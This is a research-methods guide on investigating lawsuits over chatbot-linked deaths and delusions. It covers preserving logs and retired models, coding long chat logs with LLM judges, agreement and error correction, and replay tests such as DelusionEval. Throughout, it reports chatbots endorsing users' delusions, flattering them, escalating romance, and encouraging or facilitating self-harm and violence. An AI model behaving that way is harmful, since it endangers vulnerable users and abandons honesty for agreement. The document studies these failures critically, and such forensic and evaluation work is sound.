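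Keeping everything also harms users' privacy. Tech Policy Press' *For Survivors Using Chatbots, Delete Doesn't Always Mean Deleted* objects that the 2025 order made OpenAI retain the conversations that many users had thought most private. A request to preserve only one account's data avoids most of this harm. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) advises companies to build systems that can pause deletion for a single user. The law firm also warns that traditional preservation notices miss short-lived and system-generated data, which for a chatbot would include safety scores and memory updates.

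Future logs may be harder to recover. OpenAI plans a form of encryption that would make ChatGPT conversations unreadable even to the company. If the only key is on the user's phone, a family that can't unlock the phone may never read the log. The company's only evidence might then be automated safety flags.

### When the company withdraws the model

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT by 13 February (Dupré, 2026, *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths*). Lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project responded that this would not free the company from legal responsibility. But retiring the model could make their cases harder to prove. The transcripts still show what GPT-4o wrote, but without the model nobody can test what it would have written after a safer conversation history, and any newer model tested in its place would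 be a different product.

When the Superior Court of California paused the coordinated cases on 3 February, it also barred motions about evidence. GPT-4o had ten days left in ChatGPT, and the families in those cases could not use such a motion during that time to have the model preserved.

No order or agreement to preserve GPT-4o for the lawsuits appears to be public. OpenAI may well have kept a copy, since a company can stop offering a model without deleting it, and parties to a lawsuit generally must not destroy relevant evidence. Storage is not a serious obstacle. Anthropic, for example, promised in 2025 to keep its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

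In a case about faulty brakes, the lawyers would store the car. The equivalent here begins with a frozen copy of the exact model version, meaning the numbers it learned in training. But those numbers alone aren't enough, because a persona or a memory note may have shaped the reply. The company would also have to keep:

- the system instructions and the settings that control randomness
- the software that selects memories and drops or summarises old turns
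- the safety filters, with the thresholds in force at the time

Even with all of this, a rerun may not reproduce the original reply word for word.

Companies will be reluctant to hand such valuable files to an opponent. A court could leave the files with the company, record a digital fingerprint of them so that any later change can be detected, and let experts from both sides run agreed tests under supervision.

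### Records from outside the chat

The log contains only what the user chose to type. If a user stops mentioning friends, the messages on their phone may reveal that they still texted them every day. Dated records made for other purposes give the investigator fixed points for user drift:

- Medical and pharmacy records date symptoms, diagnoses and changes of medication.
- School and work records date absences, falling grades and missed deadlines.
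- Messages to other people show how often the user was in contact with them, and whether the user asked anyone for help.
- Phone and watch data give a rough picture of sleep and of total hours in each app, including other chatbots.

These records are most useful for establishing what came first. If a user's sleep collapsed in March and heavy chatbot use began in May, the chatbot didn't start the insomnia but may have prolonged it. Device data require some caution, because a phone left untouched from midnight to seven doesn't prove that its owner was asleep.

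Ordinary objects can also help. KQED describes a painting by Mathias Habib, the Lebanese teenager whose father counted the word "flourishing" in his chats. It has the line "The flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN" on the back. If he painted it after the conversations, that would support the claim that an idea from ChatGPT had entered his thinking, but if he painted it earlier, the idea was probably already his own.

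Relatives' memories are less reliable. Matthew Raine remembered his son as extremely optimistic until the final weeks, and the family had no idea that he was suicidal. Reading the log can also change what people remember, so that an ordinary bad mood in January comes to seem like a warning. Investigators should therefore interview relatives and friends before showing them the log, if they haven't already read it.

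### Checklist

1. Have a specialist copy the user's devices before anyone browses or resets them.
2. Keep the account open, and don't type anything to the chatbot, because new messages may change its stored memories.
3. Write to the company immediately, identify the account, and ask it to pause deletion of every record in the table above, along with support emails and outside complaints.
4. Ask the company to preserve the exact model versions and surrounding software in working order.
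5. Download the user's data if you have lawful access, and keep an untouched copy.
6. Collect outside records from well before the first conversation, ideally a year or more.
7. Put everything on one timeline in one time zone, mark the gaps, and note who selected each excerpt.

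## Coding a long chat log and tracing change through it

Someone who reads a log of 20,000 messages will mostly remember the shocking ones. Researchers therefore code the log by defining categories in advance, deciding which ones apply to each message, and counting how often each category appears. They can then check whether the chatbot's behaviour, or the user's, changed between March and September.

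Before plotting change over time, investigators should write a codebook, label a sample by hand, have a language model label the rest, measure how well the labels agree, and check the rarest and most serious labels by hand, in that order. If they plot first, they may find a striking trend and lose interest in whether the labels behind it are right.

In the most detailed public example, Moore and colleagues applied 28 codes to all of the roughly 390,000 messages from their 19 users. Where they could identify the chatbot's model, it was mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o, with some GPT-5, and newer models have since succeeded both.

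### Writing the codebook

A codebook defines each code and gives examples of messages that match and messages that don't. Moore and colleagues began with 53 candidate codes and cut them to 28. Over three rounds, they labelled messages themselves, compared their labels with a language model's, and rewrote the definitions where the labels differed.

Deciding what each code excludes takes the most thought. For example, a chatbot message counts as claiming a unique connection with the user only if it compares the chatbot with other people, so "I'm the only one who gets you" counts but "You're my everything" doesn't. The code for suicidal thoughts covers present or future intent and excludes song lyrics and past episodes.

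Investigators should choose codes that fit the causal question. None of Moore and colleagues' 28 codes covers a chatbot advising someone not to see friends, so an investigator testing that allegation would have to write a new one. A codebook also needs codes for helpful replies, or the analysis can find only harm. Moore and colleagues included codes for discouraging self-harm and violence, but none for challenging a delusion.

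In a lawsuit, both sides' experts should ideally agree on the codebook before they study the last conversation. People who know how the conversations ended tend to define codes around that ending and then find signs of it throughout the log.

Anyone coding a chat log also has to decide which messages to include. ChatGPT exports a conversation as a tree, with a new branch wherever the user edited a message or asked for another reply. Moore and colleagues followed one branch per conversation and left out hidden messages, which can still influence the replies. That is reasonable for a survey of 19 people, but in a single case the abandoned branches are worth counting separately.

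### Labelling by hand, then by machine

An LLM judge is a language model that labels or scores messages by written criteria. Before relying on one, investigators need to compare its output with human labels. At least two people should label the same sample independently, without seeing the message dates or the judge's output.

For each code, Moore and colleagues hand-labelled 10 messages that the judge had flagged and 10 chosen at random, 560 in total. Three people labelled each message without seeing the judge's answer. People who can see it may be biased towards it, a risk that *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges about its own labelling form.

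The random messages are essential because the judge's misses are all among the messages it didn't flag. For a single long log, drawing the same number from every month also makes sense, because the judge may make more mistakes once the user and the chatbot have developed a private language.

Moore and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview as their judge. For each code, they gave the model the definition, one message and the three messages before it, and the model returned a score from 0 to 10. A score of 7 counted as a match for most codes. For self-harm and violence they required a 9, which reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. When investigating a death, it would be better to set a low cutoff for those codes and have people read everything the judge flags.

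Labels can also depend on which model assigns them. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same Gemini model to code about 47,000 turns from conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. They then had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 relabel a fifth of the data. The two models agreed on 86.5% of the labels for users' messages and 75.6% of the labels for chatbots' replies.

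### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of messages on which the judge and the people agree. Combining all 28 codes, Moore and colleagues' sample of 560 came out like this:

| | Most humans said yes | Most humans said no |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge said yes** | 183 | 116 |
| **Judge said no** | 8 | 253 |

They agreed on 183 + 253 = 436 messages, or 77.9%. But two people who labelled at random would also agree sometimes. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

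kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge labeled 53.4% of the messages yes, and the human majority labeled 34.1% yes. If their labels were unrelated, both would be yes for 18.2% of messages and both no for 30.7%, a chance agreement of 48.9%. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is therefore (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489), or about 0.566. Agreement among the humans was 0.613 on a version of kappa for more than two raters, so the judge did nearly as well as people did on a task they find hard.

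Kappa is most useful when a code is rare. In the half of the sample that Moore and colleagues chose at random, the judge agreed with the humans 87.1% of the time. That is higher than 77.9%, but a judge that labeled everything "no" would have agreed with them 91.1% of the time. Kappa in that half was only 0.448, and it would have been 0 for the judge that always chose "no".

Kappa doesn't show whether the judge flags too many messages or too few. In the random half, the judge flagged 49 messages and the human majority only 25, so on average the raw counts may be about twice what people would have found. The error rate also varies widely by code. Humans confirmed 11 of the 12 messages that the judge flagged as romantic interest by the chatbot, but only 4 of the 13 it flagged as giving the user or their ideas grand significance. Moore and colleagues report that grand significance appeared in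 37.5% of chatbot messages. If only about a third of those flags are right, the true share could be nearer 12%, although 13 messages are too few to be sure. An expert who presents a count in court should therefore give the error rates for that code.

### Checking rare and grave codes by hand

Two of the researchers read every user message that the judge had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal labels and 82 of the 133 violent ones, so nearly four in ten of the violent labels were wrong even with the stricter cutoff.

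Reading the flagged messages removes false alarms but can't find the cases the judge missed. Moore and colleagues note that people use many euphemisms for suicide. Investigators should search for these euphemisms separately, read the whole conversation around each confirmed message, and look closely at days when the user's sleep or behaviour changed.

The study's most alarming result is how often chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence after the 82 violent messages. Moore and colleagues give this rate as 17% in their results text but 33.3% in the figure, which shows 16.7% for discouraging violence. They also give the rate as a third in the introduction and 33.3% in their online summary. The 17% is almost certainly the rate for discouraging violence, put in the wrong place.

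Even the 33.3% figure is uncertain, because the researchers confirmed all the users' messages but relied on the judge for the chatbots' replies. In the hand-labelled sample, humans agreed with only 3 of the judge's 10 flags for facilitating violence. The judge may do better just after a violent message, when a reply is more likely to concern real violence, but the researchers didn't test that. The earlier finding that chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9% of suicidal messages has the same weakness. Both rates also describe very few people, because only two users sent five or more of the violent messages and only three sent five or more of the suicidal ones.

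### Correcting for labelling errors

If investigators know how often the judge is wrong, they can correct its total. Suppose it flags 1% of the messages in a log of 20,000, which is 200 messages. Hand-labelling has shown that it catches 80% of the messages that match the code (its sensitivity) and clears 99.5% of those that don't (its specificity). The flagged share combines correct and false flags:

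flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate here is (0.01 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.795, or about 0.63%, so about 126 messages match. The judge caught 101 of them and missed 25, and its other 99 flags are false. It wrongly flags only one harmless message in 200, but harmless messages outnumber matching ones by about 158 to 1, so about half its flags are false.

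Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way.

For a rare code, the answer depends heavily on the specificity. If it were 99.9%, the true share in this example would be 1.1%, and if it were 99%, the true share would be zero. Someone who hand-labels 200 harmless messages and finds one false flag will estimate the specificity at 99.5%, but that result is compatible with anything from about 97% to almost 100%. The formula can also give a negative answer. It did so in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* for three of four rates on a film dataset where the specificity was estimated from three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. The formula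 also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

An investigator with only 200 flags should read them all. The formula is more useful for common codes such as flattery, which may have thousands of flags in a log.

It also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same throughout the log, and a false trend can appear if they don't. Suppose the true share stays at 0.63% all year, but the user and the chatbot begin writing dark fiction in July, and the judge's specificity falls from 99.5% to 99%. The flagged share then rises from 1% to 1.5%, and a graph would show a 50% increase in suicidal messages that never happened. Hand-labelling some messages from every month would reveal the change in error rates.

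### Plotting rates over time

The basic graph shows how often a code appears each week, with separate lines for the user and the chatbot. Investigators should plot both the number and the share of messages that carry the code. The number measures how much of that content the user received, while the share is a better guide to whether the chatbot's behaviour changed. This distinction matters for the flagged messages in *Raine*.

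Eight of the 19 logs in Moore and colleagues' study were PDF or Word files without message times, so nobody could graph those users' conversations by week.

When a study combines several people, the heaviest users can dominate the result. Two of the study's 19 users account for 48% of all messages. Romantic interest appears in about 22% of all chatbot messages, but the average of each user's rate is 9%. Both figures are correct, but the 22% mostly describes a few very long relationships.

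A chatbot's behaviour can change within a conversation as well as over months. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) coded 449 sessions between older adults and an AI assistant, and marked the turns where the assistant strayed from its intended role. In five of the six types of session, these turns were rare at the start and most common in the later middle part. If a companion chatbot follows this pattern and a user's conversations get longer over the year, its average behaviour will get worse even if it behaves the same way at the fiftieth message in December as in January. Comparing messages at the same position in conversations from different months separates the two kinds of change.

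A user's longest conversation can come early, so investigators shouldn't expect conversations to lengthen steadily. In 12 of the 14 logs that contained more than one conversation, the longest came in the first half of the user's history. One user's longest, at 5,067 messages, was among the first 2% of their conversations.

#### Separating chatbot drift from user drift

A chatbot's replies may change only because the user starts sending different messages. Chu and colleagues tested for this with data from 110 people who talked once a week for four weeks to a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 that had access to their earlier sessions. When users expressed inner distress, the estimated chance that the chatbot replied with a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, and it increasingly set limits or referred them elsewhere.

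The researchers then recalculated each week's rates as if users had always expressed the same mix of distress, beliefs and requests as in week 1. The decline remained, so a change in that mix doesn't explain it. Messages could still have changed within a category, for example from mild sadness to despair, and the researchers say they couldn't fully rule this out.

An investigator can trace change in one person's log by comparing the chatbot's replies to similar messages in different months. If in March the chatbot challenged the user's claim that a neighbour was plotting against them, but in August it agreed, then its response to that claim changed. The cause might be an update, a stored memory or the user's persistence.

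#### Finding a change point

Some changes happen suddenly. A change-point analysis looks for the date that best divides a log into two periods with different rates of some behavior. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's messages are flattering in the first 11 weeks and 55% in the next 15. A computer tries every possible dividing date, calculates the average weekly percentage before and after it, and picks the date whose two averages best fit the weekly percentages.

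Some date will always fit best, even in random data. To check whether the break is real, the investigator can shuffle the weeks thousands of times and count how often the shuffled data contain an equally clear break. Neighbouring weeks tend to resemble each other, so shuffling blocks of several weeks is safer. Someone who searches 28 codes also has 28 chances of finding a break by luck. A steady rise can also look like a sudden one, so the investigator should check whether a sloping line fits just as well.

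The break becomes informative when it coincides with a known event, so the investigator should list model updates, persona changes, medical events and family crises, with their dates, before running the analysis. If flattery jumps on the day of a software update while the user's messages stay the same, the update is the likely explanation.

### Measuring which messages follow which

A simple way to study influence is to take every message with one code, count how often another code appears within the next few messages, and compare that rate with the usual rate for windows of the same length. If 10% of messages carry a code, independently of one another, about 27% of three-message windows will contain it at least once, since 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

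Moore and colleagues used this method to find that a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to send a romantic message soon after the user did. Their figure caption describes the number as an odds ratio, and it can't be a ratio of probabilities. By the paper's formula, about 52% of all three-message windows would contain a romantic chatbot message, and 7.4 times 52% is more than 100%. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises the probability from 52% to about 89%, which makes a romantic reply less than twice as likely.

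Even that increase may be partly unrelated to influence. Romantic messages cluster in romantic conversations, so any message in such a conversation will tend to have romantic messages after it. A stricter comparison would use other moments in the same conversation. It would also count the reverse, how often the user becomes romantic after the chatbot does. For a single case, it helps to find who first introduced an idea and when, because after a few hundred messages each speaker is responding to the other.

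#### Romantic messages and longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also found that romantic messages, from either the user or the chatbot, predict that the rest of the conversation will be more than twice as long, which might suggest that romance keeps people talking. For each code, the researchers compared messages with and without it at the same relative position in a conversation, such as the halfway point, and calculated how many messages followed.

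This comparison shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, but it doesn't establish that the romance came first and lengthened them. Halfway through, a 2,000-message conversation has 1,000 messages left and a 1,000-message conversation has 500, so comparing the messages remaining at the same relative position is the same as comparing total lengths. Romantic messages would also be more common in long conversations if romance usually developed only after hours of talking.

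The users also differ from one another. Someone who is lonely, free all evening and attached to a persona may both flirt more and talk longer. The researchers adjusted their margins of error because they had many messages from each person, but that doesn't remove differences between people. They acknowledge that romantic talk could promote heavy use or result from it.

A better analysis would compare conversations by the same user that had reached the same length, say 50 messages, to see whether those with a romantic message in the first 50 went on longer. Even then, the user's mood that evening could affect both the romantic messages and the conversation's length, which is time-varying confounding again. Only an experiment that varied the chatbot's romantic messages could show whether they prolong conversations.

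### Modelling who leads whom

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used logs from the same 19 people to examine whether the chatbots' delusional messages influenced the users or only echoed beliefs the users would have developed anyway. The judge had labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion.

In their model, every delusional message gives a push towards more such messages, and the push fades with each turn. The model has four kinds of influence: user on chatbot, chatbot on user, and each speaker on their own later messages. For the user's next message, it adds up what is left of all the earlier pushes:

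log-odds of a delusional message = the user's baseline + remaining push from the chatbot + remaining push from the user's own messages

Because log-odds are logarithms, adding to them multiplies the odds. A matching equation covers the chatbot's next message. The researchers estimated each push's starting strength and rate of fading from the logs. If new delusional messages arrive before the old pushes have faded, the pushes add up.

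The table shows what their average estimates imply for one delusional message. It counts only the turns of the speaker being influenced, and the half-life is the number of those turns it takes for half the influence to fade.

| Influence | Odds on the next turn | Odds on the third turn | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | × 3.5 | × 1.06 | 0.46 turns |
| Chatbot on user | × 1.7 | × 1.10 | 0.81 turns |
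| Chatbot on itself | × 2.6 | × 1.7 | 2.52 turns |
| User on themselves | × 2.1 | × 1.5 | 2.40 turns |

A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot's next reply but has almost no effect two replies later. The chatbot's effect on the user starts weaker and fades more slowly. Over whole conversations, the chatbot influenced itself most, adding 1.09 to the log-odds on average, compared with 0.38 for its influence on the user and 0.24 for the user's influence on it.

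If a chatbot's own earlier messages make it more likely to continue in the same way, a bad final reply may be partly a result of bad messages an hour before. In this model, the chatbot's consistency with itself does more to keep a delusion going than sycophancy towards the user, which much public discussion blames. Mehta and colleagues conclude that tests should check whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply.

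#### How strong the evidence is

To test whether the influence ran both ways, the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model and refitted it. The fit became much worse. The standard measure of the difference was 2,988, and anything above about 8 would have been statistically significant, though with 390,000 messages even small effects are easy to detect. The result means that the chatbot's messages help predict what the user will write next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. Statisticians call this Granger causality, and Mehta and colleagues stress that it isn't proof of causation in the ordinary sense.

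Labelling errors can make the chatbot appear to influence the user when it is only agreeing. Suppose a user is convinced for an hour that strangers are watching the house, but the judge detects this belief in only half of the user's messages. The chatbot agrees each time, in longer and clearer messages that the judge labels correctly. The chatbot's messages will then help predict the user's next one even if they have no effect on the user, because they reveal a belief that the judge missed in the user's own messages. The model treats every label as correct, although the human majority disagreed with about a third of the judge's delusion labels for users.

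The judge's instructions could also create a false link, because the judge read each message along with the three before it. If the chatbot announces a cosmic discovery and the user answers "yes, exactly", the judge may label the answer delusional because of what the chatbot wrote.

The model also resets every push to zero at the start of each new conversation, so it can't measure influence that carries over from one conversation to the next. This limit will matter most to a court interested in cumulative influence. The study supports the idea of a feedback loop within a conversation, but it didn't test whether influence builds up over months. Researchers could extend the model so that some of each push survives between conversations and fades by the day, especially when the chatbot has a memory feature.

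### What a judge with a short view can miss

A judge given only the three previous messages can't recognise a meaning that depends on older ones. When Sewell Setzer wrote about coming home, such a judge would probably have labelled the exchange only as romance. It can also miss a gradual change within one code. If a chatbot moves from "I like talking to you" to "I can't exist without you" over five months, the judge may simply mark affection as present each time.

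Chu and colleagues found that their labels hardly changed when they gave the judge 8, 12 or 16 earlier turns instead of 4. This suggests that four turns are enough context for meanings that depend on the last few minutes. But 16 turns are a tiny part of a six-month history, and the labels were broad categories such as distress and emotional support.

Investigators can partly solve the problem by pairing messages from different months, hiding the dates, and asking people or a judge model which message is more possessive or more hopeless. They can also give the judge model a dated summary of earlier events, such as a disclosed suicide plan, and see which later labels change. If the model labels "come home" as alarming only when it has the summary, someone who knows the history needs to read that message.

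### What comparison logs would add

All 19 users in Moore and colleagues' study reported harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. This selection makes sense for describing delusional spirals, but without comparison logs, nobody can tell whether the patterns they found are unusual. Chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages to these users, and might be equally sycophantic to millions of people who come to no harm. Moore and colleagues built DelusionEval from the same logs, so it starts from the same selected group.

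The most useful comparison would be between harmed users and people who used the same model in the same months for about as many hours without serious harm. Suppose 40% of the chatbot's messages to harmed users were affectionate. If 40% of its messages to the comparison users were too, affection alone couldn't explain who was harmed, although it might still be dangerous for the most vulnerable users. If only 10% were, affection would be worth investigating as a possible cause, but investigators would still have to ask whether the harmed users had invited more of it.

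Comparison logs also help to identify software changes, which would tend to appear in hundreds of accounts on the same day.

In Chu and colleagues' four-week study, the chatbot asked fewer follow-up questions as the weeks passed, even though the 110 participants weren't selected for having come to harm. An expert who finds the same decline in a dead user's log therefore can't treat it as a sign that something unusual happened to that person. The comparison is limited because weekly sessions with a researcher's chatbot are very different from hundreds of messages a day.

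An investigator can also compare the week before the harm with earlier weeks in the same log when the user was distressed but stayed safe. This holds constant the user's upbringing, long-term illness and temperament, but not recent events such as a breakup. If the chatbot encouraged hopelessness in the last week but had challenged it in all the earlier ones, that difference deserves attention.

Companies hold nearly all the logs needed for a proper comparison. Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymised records with independent researchers, including worrying cases that didn't end in reported harm. Those cases would be especially valuable because researchers could use them to learn what was different when a conversation that looked just as dangerous ended safely.

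## Replaying the conversation with the history or the final reply changed

Two users with similar logs may still differ in ways that no log records. A replay test avoids that problem by keeping one user's real message and changing only what the model sees before it:

1. Choose a user message in the log and cut the conversation off right after it.
2. Decide how much of the earlier conversation to include, for example all of it, the last 20 messages or none.
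3. Give that text to the model and collect its next reply.
4. Score the reply by written criteria, such as whether it encourages self-harm.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, then go back to step 2 and change the history.

Each version of the conversation has to be replayed many times because a model's replies are partly random, so a single safe reply could be due to chance. If 30 of 100 replies are harmful with the full history and 5 of 100 without it, the history made a harmful reply six times as likely.

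### DelusionEval

For *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues took 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 of the 19 users whose logs they had coded. At every user message, the model under test received the stretch up to that point and wrote one reply, and an LLM judge scored that reply. The next test went back to the original transcript, so the new replies never affected what came later.

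The judge looked for 16 behaviours in five groups: sycophantic, delusional (such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient), relationship (such as expressing romantic interest), facilitating harm and discouraging harm. Every model in the table now has a successor.

| | Delusional behaviour | Facilitated self-harm | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86.2% | 7.0% | 28.0% |
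| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | 1.0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 3.0% | 25.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.0% | 7.0% | 37.4% |

#### Adding earlier messages

Moore and colleagues then put up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation in front of each stretch. They did this only with GPT-5.4. With no extra messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of the relevant tests, and with 350 extra messages it failed in 41.1%. (The 30.0% for GPT-4o in the table is the opposite measure, how often it did discourage self-harm.)

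The self-harm tests came from only 40 stretches and six users. The 41.1% figure also excludes stretches with fewer than 350 messages before them, while the 30.0% figure includes all stretches. Part of the rise may therefore reflect a difference between long and short conversations. An investigator who replays one disputed message avoids this problem, because every version of the history ends with the same message.

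#### Controlling for what the chatbot had already written

A longer history usually contains more bad replies, and a model may simply continue in the same way. To separate this from the number of messages, the researchers fitted an equation for each group of behaviours:

chance of the behaviour = baseline + a × (extra messages ÷ 100) + b × (share of the chatbot's earlier messages with that behaviour ÷ 10%)

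The number *a* is the effect of 100 more messages when the share of earlier chatbot messages that show the behaviour stays the same. It was about 6 percentage points for relationship behaviours, 4 for delusional ones and −4 for discouraging harm. The researchers found no clear effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm.

By this estimate, if 30% of the chatbot's messages are romantic in each of two histories and one history is 100 messages longer, the next reply would be romantic about 6 percentage points more often after the longer history.

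The control cannot establish Moore and colleagues' conclusion that the effect of depth goes beyond the chatbot's accumulated messages, because it counts only earlier examples of the same behaviour. The equation for romantic replies, for example, leaves out any delusions the chatbot endorsed and everything the user wrote. To find out whether length itself matters, the researchers would have needed harmless histories of the same length.

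A court may not want this control, because the chatbot's earlier bad replies are part of the history, and subtracting their effect understates how much the whole history changed the final reply.

### Why a replay may not reproduce the original

GPT-4o produced 64% of the original chatbot messages in these stretches, and another 26% came from a model not identified in the logs. But when the researchers ran GPT-4o again, it showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of tests, compared with 86.2% in the transcripts.

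Some of that gap would appear even in a perfect replay, because the researchers chose stretches full of the behaviours they wanted to test. If someone picks the runs of coin tosses with the most heads and tosses the same coins again, the new runs will usually have fewer heads. Moore and colleagues say in their online summary that they expected a drop for this reason.

The rest of the gap may come from other differences between the replay and the original conversations. The replay had no ChatGPT system instructions or memories from other conversations. It used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, which may not be the one these users talked to. It showed the model at most 20 messages, while the original chatbot may have had hundreds in its context window. Nobody has measured how much of the 36-point gap each of these differences explains.

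Results also depend on how an investigator connects to the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT website with OpenAI's API, the connection that programmers and most researchers use. Across 56 conversations of 20 turns, GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for bad behaviour through the API as on the website, and referred users to help about one-fortieth as often. GPT-5 was somewhat worse on the website. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good through the API. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed, though the model's name in the API had not changed.

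An API replay can therefore make the original chatbot look better or worse than it was, so an expert can't correct for the difference by a fixed amount.

#### What this means for expert evidence

Some selection is unavoidable in a lawsuit, because people dispute a final reply only when it looks bad. Suppose an expert replays the last message 200 times and gets a similarly harmful reply 10 times. The company may call the original reply a rare accident, and the family may say the replay lacks the memory that caused it. The 5% rate is consistent with both explanations, and it doesn't cast doubt on what the chatbot wrote, which is recorded in the log.

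The expert can find out which account is more likely by first testing the replay on ordinary messages. To avoid the selection problem, the expert would pick 200 user messages at random from the same log, replay each one, and compare the new replies with the real ones. If the real chatbot flattered the user in 60% of its replies and the replay does so in 58%, the set-up is probably close to the original, at least for flattery. If the replay does so in only 35%, something is missing. The expert can then restore the memories, the instructions and the exact model version one at a time to see which of them brings the rate close to 60%. A bad match on flattery is a strong reason to distrust the 5%, though a good match doesn't guarantee that the replay reproduces rare behaviour well.

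### Why history changes a chatbot's replies

Language models pick up and continue patterns in the text they are given, which researchers call in-context learning. This lets a chatbot adopt a user's vocabulary and tone, but it may also lead the chatbot to continue a delusion that fills its context window.

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested how conversation history affects a chatbot's replies. They used a 116-turn conversation in which a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, and GPT-5 wrote the chatbot's side. The team sent five models a worrying message, such as one about stopping psychiatric medication, with none of the conversation before it, the first 50 turns or all of it. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 for risk and for safety.

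The same history had opposite effects on different models. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. GPT-5.2 Instant's safety score rose from 1.71 with no history to 2.71 after 50 turns. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 with the full history. Grok 4.1 Fast was already risky with no history.

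GPT-5.2 Instant's replies suggest why history can help. The model often treated Lee's ideas as metaphor or philosophy when it had no history, but with the full history, it brought up his earlier statement that the chatbot was the only part of reality he was still certain of and treated it as a warning sign. Depending on how developers trained it, a model may continue the pattern set by an old message about a simulation or treat that message as evidence that the user is unwell.

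These results have some limits. The later turns were darker, so longer histories also had darker content, and the study can't separate the two effects. The raters knew how much history each model had been given, and the team collected only one reply for nearly every combination. The tested models were also continuing a conversation that GPT-5 had written, and their own replies might never have led to the same point.

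In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models, imitating a user who slowly becomes psychotic. Each model's own replies formed its side of the history. Claude Haiku 4.5 first raised the possibility of a mental health problem on day 3. Claude Opus 4.1 did so abruptly on day 21, and four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently identified the problem from day 21 but never suggested a break from the chatbot. Each model had only one conversation, so the exact days could differ in another run.

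#### Changes in opinions and actions

A long history can also change the opinions a model expresses. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a task. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated position had shifted in 54.7% of cases. When it had to choose an action instead, its choice shifted in 40.6%. Grok 4 shifted on 27.2% of political questions after only reading long texts, without any debate. Some answers would probably have changed anyway because of randomness.

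In persuasion tests with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the models' stated opinions changed in the first few rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. If companion chatbots behave similarly, one might agree early that a user's family is hostile and only much later help the user cut them off. An investigator would then date the drift too early by checking only for agreement, or too late by checking only for harmful advice.

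Geng and colleagues also blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question, and the shifts didn't consistently shrink. The general slant of a text may matter more than its specific claims, although the researchers say the mechanism is unclear. So in a replay test, deleting the twenty most alarming messages from a log may leave most of its influence intact.

#### Subject matter, instructions and memory

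The subject of a conversation seems to matter as well as its length. *The Assistant Axis* measured how far a model's internal activity moved from its usual assistant character. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, it moved far in therapy-like talks and philosophical ones about AI, but only slightly in coding and writing.

The company's instructions may also lose influence as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a hypothesis that the model gives them less weight as they compete with more text. If so, repeating the instructions later in the conversation should reduce the drift, and a replay can test this.

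Even a short memory can have a large effect. Jain and colleagues used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that a stored profile of the user raised excessive agreement the most, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable after artificial conversations that had nothing to do with the user. Researchers who compare a long history with an empty one may therefore attribute to the user's conversation an effect that any conversation would have had.

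#### Whose words changed the reply

An investigator may want to know whether the chatbot's earlier messages or the user's led to the final reply. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of how well models follow long conversations, compares a full history with one that keeps the user's turns but removes the substance of the chatbot's. An investigator can make the same comparison with a disputed log. However, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that removing the chatbot's replies also shortens the text and moves the other messages, so a change in the result may not come from the content of those replies. Replacing them with bland replies of the same length is a fairer test.

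### What a replay can and cannot establish

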